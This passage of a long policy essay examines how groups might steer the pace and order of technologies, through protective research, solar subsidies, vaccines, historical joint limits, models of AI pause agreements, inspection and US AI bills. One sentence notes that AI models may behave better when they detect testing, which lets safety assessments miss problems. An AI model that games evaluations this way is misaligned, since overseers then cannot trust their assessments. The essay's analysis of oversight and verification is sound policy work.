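Suppose a group doubles the effort on protection from the start. With the exponent λ in the research equation at 0.5, research goes 1.41 times as fast, so protection arrives after 12/1.41 years, or about 8.5, which closes the gap. Protection would still arrive in time if the group waited about five years before doubling the effort.

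The result depends on λ, which nobody knows well:

| λ | Arrival of protection with doubled effort | Remaining risk from the gap | Effort needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 6 | none | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | year 8.5 | none | 1.4 times |
| 0.39 (Stockfish) | year 9.2 | none | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 (average estimate) | year 10.4 | about 2% | 2.5 times |

Even at the lowest value, doubling the effort removes more than three-quarters of the risk.

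The example assumes perfect protection. If protection only cut the yearly chance of disaster from 5 percent to 1 percent, the risk over the next thirty years would still be 26 percent, and closing the gap would look like a small achievement. Bostrom concedes that the order in which technologies arrive does not solve the problem if destruction is permanently easier than protection.

People also have to use the protection. Sandberg mentions that the American military resented permissive action links, was slow to install them, and may at one point have set the codes to all zeros.

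### Why a small group can do this

A group's effect on research depends on its size relative to the field it joins. Suppose 100 units of effort a year go into the dangerous technology and only 1 unit into the protection, and a group controls one further unit that it could put into either. If it keeps that unit out of the dangerous field, it reduces the effort there by about 1 percent, and with λ at 0.5 the danger arrives about 18 days later. If it puts the unit into protection, it doubles that field's effort, and protection arrives three and a half years earlier, a change in timing about seventy times as large.

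Protective work also needs less agreement than withholding a harmful technology. Suppose ten groups could each build a harmful technology, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is a good idea. If they judge independently, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of them builds it. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas called this the *unilateralist's curse*. Similarly, if ten funders each have an independent 20 percent chance of seeing the merit of a good protective project, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one pays for it. In Hirshleifer's terms, inventing a protection is often a best-shot problem, while withholding a dangerous technology is a weakest-link problem.

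The unilateralist's curse still applies to projects that only look protective. Some virologists have made viruses more transmissible to prepare for pandemics, and one funder who believes in this approach is enough for such work to go ahead.

Protective fields can stay neglected for a long time because whoever pays for them gets only a small part of the benefit. Sandberg adds that early work in a new field tends to teach people the most, and that unglamorous work is often a good sign. A field that large companies already fund heavily is a poor choice for a small group, however important the field is.

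### How Germany made solar panels cheaper for everyone

The best evidence that a minority can change a technology's direction comes from solar power, a substitute for fossil fuels. In 2000, Germany began to guarantee owners of solar panels a high fixed price for their electricity for twenty years. All electricity customers paid for this through their bills. Germany produces about 5 percent of the world's economic output and has little sun, yet in some years of the early 2000s it installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity, according to *Cross-Border Cost Reductions from PV Capacity in Germany* (Müsgens, 2017).

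Solar panels have strongly increasing returns. Sandberg gives the usual rule that the price drops by about 20 percent each time cumulative shipments double. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) observes that panels also cost nearly the same in most countries, though not in Japan, where protectionism separated local prices from the world average after 2010. The price is therefore close to a collective variable, and German customers were lowering it for everybody.

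Müsgens credits Germany with about 46 percent of the fall in solar prices from 2000 to the end of 2009 and about a third of the fall to 2015. The method assumes that only installing panels makes them cheaper, and divides the credit according to who installed them. It does not estimate what prices would have been without Germany. At the end of 2015, Germany had about 40 of the world's roughly 230 gigawatts of solar capacity. If we subtract those 40 and change nothing else, the 20 percent rule gives a price only about 6 percent higher. But other countries bought panels partly because Germany had already made them cheaper, so without Germany they would have bought fewer or bought them later.

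*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden 2022) models how solar panel makers decided whether to invest in better products from 2010 to 2015. In the model, without subsidies in any country, solar adoption would have been 51 percent lower from the loss of customers alone, and 78 percent lower after also counting the improvements that manufacturers would not have made. Gerarden also estimates that 86 percent of the extra adoption due to innovation caused by Germany's subsidies took place in other countries.

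A competing explanation is that Chinese factories caused most of the fall in solar prices. China's share of the world's solar cell production rose from 14 to 60 percent between 2006 and 2013, while prices dropped rapidly, according to ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020). Gerarden's own results are compatible with this, since better panel efficiency explains only 3 to 32 percent of the fall in production costs. Buchholz, Dippl and Eichenseer (2019), in *Subsidizing renewables as part of taking leadership in international climate policy*, credit policies that created demand, such as Germany's.

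The two accounts are compatible if Chinese companies built their factories to serve a market that Germany had done much to create. Gregory Nemet, who wrote a book on how solar power became cheap, holds roughly this view. He says in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Plunging solar energy prices spell bright future for clean electricity* that German demand "catalyzed the learning curve" and that Chinese manufacturers then refined production.

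Germany could not have made solar power competitive alone. *The dynamics of technology diffusion and the impacts of climate policy instruments* (2013) concluded from a simulation that the capacity needed to make new energy technologies competitive was too large for Germany, or even for all of Europe. Japan, the United States and China also subsidised solar power, and they later became larger markets than Germany. Germany's purchases probably mattered most because they came early, much as the first 21 adopters can determine which technology wins in Arthur's model.

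Influence of this kind is expensive and does not protect the share held by the group that pays for it. Germany's solar subsidies influenced the direction of energy technology, but the country ended up with a smaller share of the solar business. *Germany's Sunshine Daydream*, a critical opinion piece in Project Syndicate, put the subsidies at more than $130 billion, close to 4 percent of a year's German output. Chinese companies took over most of the industry, and Q-Cells, a German company that had briefly been the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012.

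Solar power also came late as a protection, after the world had burned coal on a large scale for two centuries. The original version of *Differential technology development* makes the general point that changing the timing can still help when a harmful technology is already widespread.

### Vaccines in eleven months

COVID-19 vaccines also arrived after the danger, but much sooner than any earlier vaccine had. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The previous record was the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which took about four years.

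Much of the speed came from well-timed spending. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, committed about $18 billion, or 0.02 percent of the world's output that year. It backed several vaccines at once and paid for mass production before trials had shown which of them worked, so companies could run steps in parallel that they normally take in sequence. How many months this saved is uncertain. Pfizer took no American research money, though it had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion, so without the programme the first vaccine might have arrived at about the same time, with fewer doses of the other vaccines to follow.

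Small groups played a clearer role in the years before the pandemic. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found that a small chemical change stopped the immune system from reacting violently to messenger RNA, the molecule used in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Few funders were interested then. In the following decade, while studying a different disease, MERS, Barney Graham's group at the National Institutes of Health and its collaborators worked out how to hold a coronavirus protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Without this work, the companies could hardly have designed a vaccine in days.

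Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year of use. But rich countries bought most of the early doses, so a country's wealth strongly affected how soon its people were vaccinated.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a wider following in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. Buterin called the programme *d/acc*, where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The name is a reply to "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin wants to speed up defence in particular: sturdier infrastructure, protection from disease, computer security, and tools that help people judge whether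 information is true.

Buterin puts more weight than Bostrom on speeding up defence, as opposed to slowing offence. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting includes surveillance, because it makes rules easier to enforce, whereas Buterin prefers protections that people can run for themselves. He fears that a central authority strong enough to stop every danger would itself become a danger.

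Several projects since 2025 have paid for protective uses of AI, and the clearest results are in computer security. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, with total prizes of about $30 million. Seven teams entered AI systems that had to find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. A month earlier, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers were preparing to exploit.

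Results come quickly in this field because a computer can test whether a repair works, but they come more slowly in biology. In November 2025, OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up that aims to prepare medicines in advance for biological threats that AI could help create. A company like that can show that a medicine works in a laboratory, but it may not be able to show that the medicine makes a difference until an attack happens.

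Britain's AI Security Institute started a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research in July 2025. Faster safety research could reduce the danger directly and also make companies more willing to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's first example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and two firms could hold each other to a slower pace if the hazard were at least 5 percent per period. If doubling the research effort raised the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.71 of the firms' top speed, that cutoff would fall to about 3 percent. A group without an AI company could influence the pace by funding safety research, though £15 million is very little next to what the leading companies spend on capabilities.

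### When protective work feeds the danger

Software that finds flaws for a defender will also find them for an attacker, and DARPA's contestants agreed to publish their systems. Research meant to make AI safer has also helped people build new kinds of AI. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that recognise a repeated pattern and continue it. Mamba's developers then tested their design for that ability. The effect on the pace of AI was probably small, but nobody can measure it.

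In the example with the two-year gap, doubling the effort brings protection forward by three and a half years. The gap would stay the same only if this work also brought the danger forward by three and a half years, which is a demanding condition. Work that brings the danger forward by less may still do some harm, because people also need time for other preparations.

Some protections can't be fully developed before the danger appears. Nobody can test a vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet, and Amodei similarly argues that researchers can't learn what later AI systems will do from systems that are too weak. The best protections to fund early are therefore the ones that don't depend on details of the threat, such as cleaner indoor air or the vaccines Sandberg suggests against a whole class of viruses.

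### Guessing wrong

People are often bad at predicting what a technology will be used for. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, thought it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how radar waves scatter from surfaces. Soviet censors saw no military value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers used a translation of it to design stealth aircraft.

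Sandberg replies that some cases are easy, since people can tell in advance that a new long-lasting poison is bad and that solar power is mostly good. Judgement is also more reliable when a technology improves in small steps, when it spreads slowly, or when the protection acts directly on the harm. General-purpose technologies such as AI are the hardest to judge.

*Beyond Defensive Technology*, a post that builds on the ideas of Bostrom and Buterin, looks for technologies that work only when used for defence. If engineers could build many of these, funders would need much less foresight. Perhaps some security tools could come close, for instance by running only on computers whose owners have agreed to be tested.

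Groups may also disagree about what counts as safer. A missile shield that reassures one country may alarm another. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that an advance which helps attack and defence equally is neutral, but is an advantage if a country "we identify as responsible" makes it. Most countries consider themselves responsible, so they could judge the same advance differently. If a small group can steer technology towards what it considers safe, so can its rivals.

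### Would others have done it anyway?

A group adds less than it spends if other funders respond by spending less. Suppose the group doubles the effort on protection and the others then halve their spending. The total is 1.5 times the old level, and with λ at 0.5 protection arrives in year 9.8, just in time.

Neglect may also be temporary. Suppose other funders would notice the danger in year 6 and quadruple the effort from then on. Research would then go twice as fast, protection would arrive in year 9, and the group's money would have made no difference to the gap. I think this is the most serious objection to funding protections against well-known dangers. It is much weaker for a danger that few people take seriously before it arrives, like coronaviruses in 2015. Funding protection unnecessarily also wastes money without doing harm, whereas a group that builds a dangerous technology because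 it assumes others would do so anyway may be the first to build it.

### Less time to prepare

AI could speed up research on both the danger and the protection. If it made all research ten times as fast, the danger would arrive after 1 year and the protection after 1.2 years. The gap would shrink to about ten weeks, and the risk of disaster during it to about 1 percent, if the chance of disaster per year stayed the same. Bostrom used a similar argument in 2002 to suggest that it would be good to get superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence would shorten the time between dangerous devices and the defences against them. That argument doesn't apply to dangers from the superintelligence itself.

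Steering technology in a safer direction also fails if AI speeds up danger more than protection, which often needs clinical trials, factories and the cooperation of millions of people. Suppose AI makes research on the danger ten times as fast but work on the protection only three times as fast. If the danger then arrives after 1 year and the protection after 4, the risk from the gap rises to 14 percent. Doubling the effort on protection lowers this only to 9 percent. Closing the gap would take sixteen times the effort, which is beyond a small group in most fields.

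Groups that want to affect the order in which technologies arrive therefore have reason to spend early and to remove the steps that AI can't speed up, for example by building vaccine factories before anyone needs them. Buterin doubted in January 2025 that this would be enough if superintelligence was only a few years away. He proposed making companies and users liable for the harm their AI does and, if that was too weak, preparing a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. A group could not bring about such a cut by funding research, because governments and chipmakers would have to agree to it.

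## What would it take to set the pace together?

A country or company that fears falling behind has less to fear if its rivals slow down too. Governments and scientists have agreed on joint limits for dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. One agreement has nearly eliminated a class of chemicals, but the Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet Union, which had signed it, from building the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

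### Four joint limits

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with guidelines that called for stricter containment of riskier experiments, for example by using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. It began to relax them about two years later because the feared accidents had not happened.

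As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause. Most gene splicers depended on a few public funders, they had to publish their methods to get credit, and the pause lasted only seven months. The rules came under more strain once a valuable product was in sight. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that the institutes had not yet certified, and had to destroy their copies and start again. Genentech, the start-up that first made human insulin, in 1978, built its genes from chemicals, a method the rules did not cover.

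Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to stop completely. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could sell replacements. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

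In 2018, scientists who sample the air far from any factory reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since 2012. Factories that broke the ban saved a little money, but the gas they released spread through the air all over the world, where it could be detected. A year later, another team traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal factories, and emissions soon fell again.

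The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. Members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and considered germs unreliable. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret programme, partly through a supposedly civilian agency called Biopreparat, until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some foreign experts believed them. Defectors began describing the programme in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

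The norm against making babies from edited embryos was weaker still. Scientists at a 2015 summit called it irresponsible to go ahead before the method was safe and society broadly agreed, and Chinese guidelines forbade it but carried no clear criminal penalty. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a crime. No one else has publicly repeated the experiment.

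| Limit | Who could break it | Substitute | How cheating came to light | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | A small number of laboratories with shared funders | Safer versions of the same experiments | Published methods, colleagues | A few months' head start |
| CFCs | A few large companies, later small illegal factories | Other gases | Air samples | Slightly lower costs |
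| Biological weapons | Any state with good laboratories | Nuclear weapons, for a superpower | Defectors, an accident | Possibly great in a war |
| Edited babies | Any well-equipped fertility laboratory | Embryo screening, for most inherited diseases | A journalist, then the scientist himself | Fame |

Frontier AI resembles CFCs in some ways and germ weapons in others. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and their data centres are too big to hide easily. But nobody can tell from outside what the chips are computing, and a state that wants the strongest AI has no good substitute for it. If supporters of racing are right, cheating could also bring enormous gains. A cheat who moved the frontier forward would change the pace for everyone, whereas the edited genes affected only the children who carried them.

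### Why an agreement to pause can run out of time

A country that agrees to pause needs to know how much time it would have to respond if its rival cheated. Gan calculates this in *Agreements Have a Clock* for two countries that stop improving their AI but continue safety research. One is six months behind the other and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader made no progress.

Gan gives each country's survival a value of 1 and control over the future a further value of 4. If both countries pause or both race, each gets half of that control, so survival with that share is worth 3. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a joint race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1. Each country's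 share of control is the same in both cases, but the pause is worth two and a half times as much because catastrophe is less likely and the deduction is smaller.

A country does even better by cheating. If one country races in secret while the other waits, the cheat gets full control, worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and the other country gets 0.6. If the other finds out in time, it starts racing too, and both get 1. Cheating stops being the better choice once the chance of being found out in time reaches about 32 percent, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

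Inspectors find a secret project "in time" if they uncover it before the follower catches up with the paused leader, which takes twelve months if the project begins at the start of the pause. Inspectors who would need 31 months on average to uncover a project have about a 32 percent chance of finding it within twelve. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more.

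| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must find a secret project | Value of the pause after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1, so both countries would rather race than pay for inspection once the last column falls below 1. In this example that happens just before month 19, although neither country's AI has improved. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. The agreement would shorten to 11 months if a paused programme took two months to restart, or if compute doubled every three months.

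The follower in Gan's model does weak research of its own and gets 81 percent of its speed from the leader's ideas. A rival with stronger research would catch up faster. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. If research speed grows with the square root of compute (an exponent of 0.5), an equally skilled Chinese programme could do research at a third of the American speed. Gan's results for rivals of about this strength imply that the agreement would last between 2.5 and 8 months. A rival six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not start an agreement unless inspection became cheaper.

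If both countries are equally advanced, any secret progress immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement can then work only if a small lead is not enough to win. In Gan's example, the two countries can keep the agreement for about a year if one needs a twelve-month lead to dominate the other, but they can't keep it at all if six months are enough.

Some changes to the agreement would make it last longer. If the follower also had to match the leader's safety research, the joint pause would be safer and worth more to both, and in Gan's example it would last about 25 months instead of 19. The countries could also agree to stop adding chips. Gan doesn't model that, but in the equations the time to catch up shrinks only because compute grows. Halting new chips would be a bigger sacrifice than pausing research alone, since companies also use new chips to serve their customers.

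The threat to restart must also be believable. With the payoffs above, a country that discovers cheating does better by racing (1) than by continuing to wait (0.6). But Gan also runs the model with the much higher risks of the scenario it is based on, in which a race at the beginning of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A country would then rather let its rival win than race, so the rival has no reason to fear discovery. Racing becomes safe enough for the threat to work only after about six months of safety research, and by month 10 inspection costs too much.

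Gan chose the values in this game for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The game also assumes that catching up with the paused leader is very valuable. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader but then has nobody to learn from, and the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting on schedule. Cheating is therefore tempting mainly if a country can do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as disabling its rival's networks. Deterrence also does not guarantee safety, because a reckless government that cheats anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of getting away with it.

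In the simulation, a joint pause reduces the risk of catastrophe much more if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If it does, the risk is 80 percent after a race, 27 percent after a one-year pause, and 7 percent after a two-year pause. If it doesn't, the risk is 99 percent after a race and 79 percent after a two-year pause.

### What inspectors would have to see

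A pause is the simplest joint limit, but most current proposals would let development continue at a lower speed. They rely mainly on caps on research compute, waiting periods, and rules that block models without a convincing *safety case*. A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Gan compared rough equivalents of these rules when one country obeys them and its rival keeps racing. In this comparison, the waiting period required researchers to use a model from some months earlier, and the safety-case rule capped the risk per month.

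| Rule for the leading country | Risk of catastrophe with a racing rival | What inspectors must see |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Nothing |
| Research capped at 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% | How many chips a developer has and what it uses them for |
| Waiting period | 87% | When training ended and which models researchers use |
| Ceiling on risk | 97% | The model itself and the evidence that it is safe |

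If there were no rival, the waiting period would cut the leader's own risk from 75 to 68 percent, and the ceiling would cut it to 65. Both rules slow development most near the end, when the systems are most dangerous and a racing rival can catch up. The cap spreads the delay more evenly. Gan doesn't test these rules with both countries obeying them, so the results are little help in choosing a rule for a treaty. They are a reason for caution about imposing the waiting period or the ceiling on one country alone.

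Gan's cap reduces research from half of a developer's compute to a twentieth. If research speed scales with the square root of research compute, research slows to about a third of its former speed. Inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity a data centre uses, but they have a harder time telling research from ordinary business, because an AI agent that writes software for a customer does much the same calculations as one that writes software for the company's own research team.

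A waiting period is almost impossible to check from outside a company, but evaluators inside could read logs of which model each team is using. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) explains that Anthropic's 14-day wait still allows safety and security work with the new model. Evaluators would therefore have to decide, for example, whether a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably counts as safety or capability work. They would also have to decide which models are capable enough to trigger the wait.

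A safety-case rule is the most direct, because it is based on whether a particular system is dangerous. It also depends most on judgement. Assessors need access to the model before the company starts using it internally, and enough skill to find the flaws in the company's argument. Models may behave better when they can tell they are being tested, so even a thorough assessment could miss a problem. The AI Futures Project judged that if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent. Nobody has run such a system for frontier AI, so the estimate is an educated guess.

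American law could put evaluators inside American companies, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's inspectors read the internal logs of its best laboratory. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove a country's compliance can also endanger that country. A first agreement between rivals would probably have to rely on checking chips and buildings, and leave waiting periods and safety cases to each country's law.

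### Proposals from the industry

The employees' July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. It does not call for an immediate slowdown, but its signatories want the option to slow down later. Its website lists 1,171 signatories. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

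John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement helps make it common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. That matters if the companies are in a trust dilemma, where each will hold back only if it expects the others to.

Amodei's three steps from September start with outside evaluators inside each company because, without them, nobody could check any later promise about pace. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. In November, he proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five parts that Parekh summarises:

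- Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would have the access of employees.
- A waiting period would apply before a significantly more capable model could help to improve the next one.
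- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety and security.

Amodei would make the waiting period 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the difference to investors' pressure to keep up with rivals. If both numbers are taken at face value, a company is willing to wait much longer when its rivals have to do the same.

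### Plans for the United States and China

Gan summarises the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario in which the two leading countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. The five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example, so Plan A would need much cheaper inspection, slower growth in chips, or larger gains from cooperating.

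A draft treaty that researchers published in November 2025 would halt dangerous advances until development could continue safely, while letting people keep today's safe applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the calculations used in a training run and track AI chips to enforce the limit. It would also restrict dangerous research, since better methods could produce a stronger system within the same limit. Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, because a new idea can be developed and written down without a large facility.

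Neither government has adopted either plan. In September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline may help the two sides avoid misunderstandings, but it doesn't slow AI development.

Both plans would also leave most of the world out of the decision. A country with 5 percent of the world's resources would have little more say over a pace that Washington and Beijing agreed on than over one set by their race. It might well prefer the slower, agreed pace, and it could have some influence if the agreement depended on its chip factories or inspectors.

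### What governments have done

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. The president's AI task force has since given the companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Audits could later make it easier to check whether companies keep to a speed limit, but the Accord's controls and audits do not set one.

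Three serious proposals for frontier AI were before members of Congress on 4 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would control:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.
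- The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much goes into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

Only the SAFE AI Act addresses pace directly, and it is still a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three with support from both parties, though just one Republican backs it. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill to replace differing state laws with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in force, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original,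 has not formally joined it.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed a committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January, the government would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once, but most of the act's other measures would not apply until mid-2028. If compute keeps doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, developers would have eight times as much in mid-2028 as in January.

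### Who gains from a speed limit?

Critics reasonably ask who would write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition between unregulated companies could end very badly. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and he doesn't want the industry to police itself. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups also asked Senate leaders to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards.

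A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered the bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei's November principles are considerably stricter on paper. Companies that ask for regulation in general can still try to weaken a particular law, so their draft bills are better evidence of what they want than their essays.

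Rules can also protect large companies unintentionally. If audits cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company earning $50 billion and 10 percent from one earning $500 million. The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's proposal are meant to avoid this by placing the main duties on the largest or most advanced developers. A waiting period can even help smaller rivals, because it applies to the model that moves the frontier and gives everyone behind it time to catch up. A permanent cap on total compute would be more likely to keep today's leaders in place if it let them keep the chips they already have.

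### Can competitors agree to slow down?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, because cartels raise prices that way. Companies may therefore need the government's support for some of the coordination that Amodei proposes. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies had presented their cooperation as a way to solve the pollution problem faster, and they settled the case. A judge asked to approve a joint delay in AI would have to decide whether the agreement protects the public or the companies' profits.

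Companies can still do a lot separately, such as publishing their own rules or letting evaluators in. Congress could also exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust law, or set a speed limit itself so that the companies would not need to agree. Antitrust law is therefore a stronger objection to private deals than to a public speed limit. But a public limit would do nothing to bring in a competitor abroad.

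### The price of waiting

A slower pace would delay benefits too. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If delaying AI by a year held up treatments that would have saved a tenth of them, 6 million more people would die.

The same arithmetic can favour delay. Cutting the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives on average, so a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk by even that much. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful developer, will reach the opposite conclusion. Slowing the most dangerous research while leaving medical tools alone would reduce the harm from delay, though the most capable general models may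 also be the best at medicine.

### Rivals that nobody can inspect

An agreement needs a reliable initial count of chips, because inspectors won't notice that a chip is missing if they don't know it exists. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by more than a million. A government that wanted to cheat could leave smuggled chips off its declaration. It would still have to power and cool them, and a large hidden data centre might show up in satellite images or electricity records. Many small data centres would be harder to find, although spreading a training run across them makes the run slower and more difficult.

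People have often been better than instruments at detecting secret projects. Defectors revealed the Soviet germ programme, and a journalist broke the story of the gene-edited babies after finding documents about the experiment. A treaty could protect and reward people who report a secret AI project. But such reports depend on many people knowing about the project, and a government that used AI agents to do most of the research would need to trust far fewer people with the secret.

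## Would loyal AI advisers for every group solve the problem?

The AI agents that could help a government hide a secret project could also help governments and companies reach agreements they would otherwise miss. Suppose alignment research succeeds and every group gets an AI adviser that faithfully pursues what the group wants. Each adviser could warn its *principals*, the people it works for, that a race was likely to end badly. It could also suggest a way out and negotiate with the other advisers at any hour. If that were enough, a group's lack of control over the pace of AI might be temporary.

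### The dispute over aligned representatives

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defended an optimistic view of this kind in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects people to ask their AI systems what will happen under different ways of running a company or government, and to choose another way if the answer is that people would lose all power. This doesn't require them to be wise or cooperative, because shareholders, board members and politicians generally want to keep their own power.

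David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that even fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily solve *collective action problems* in people's favour. In these problems, everyone gains if all act together, but each gains more by acting alone. Duvenaud wasn't certain, and said his view depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or the cleverest might compete to be first to make an irreversible commitment, while the others refuse any complicated deal for fear of losing out later.

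Suppose two states are dividing 10 units. If one binds itself to accept no less than 8, the other can only choose between 2 and nothing, so it takes 2. If both do this at the same time, their demands add up to 16 and neither gets anything. Faster diplomats could make this worse, since each state would have to hurry more to commit first.

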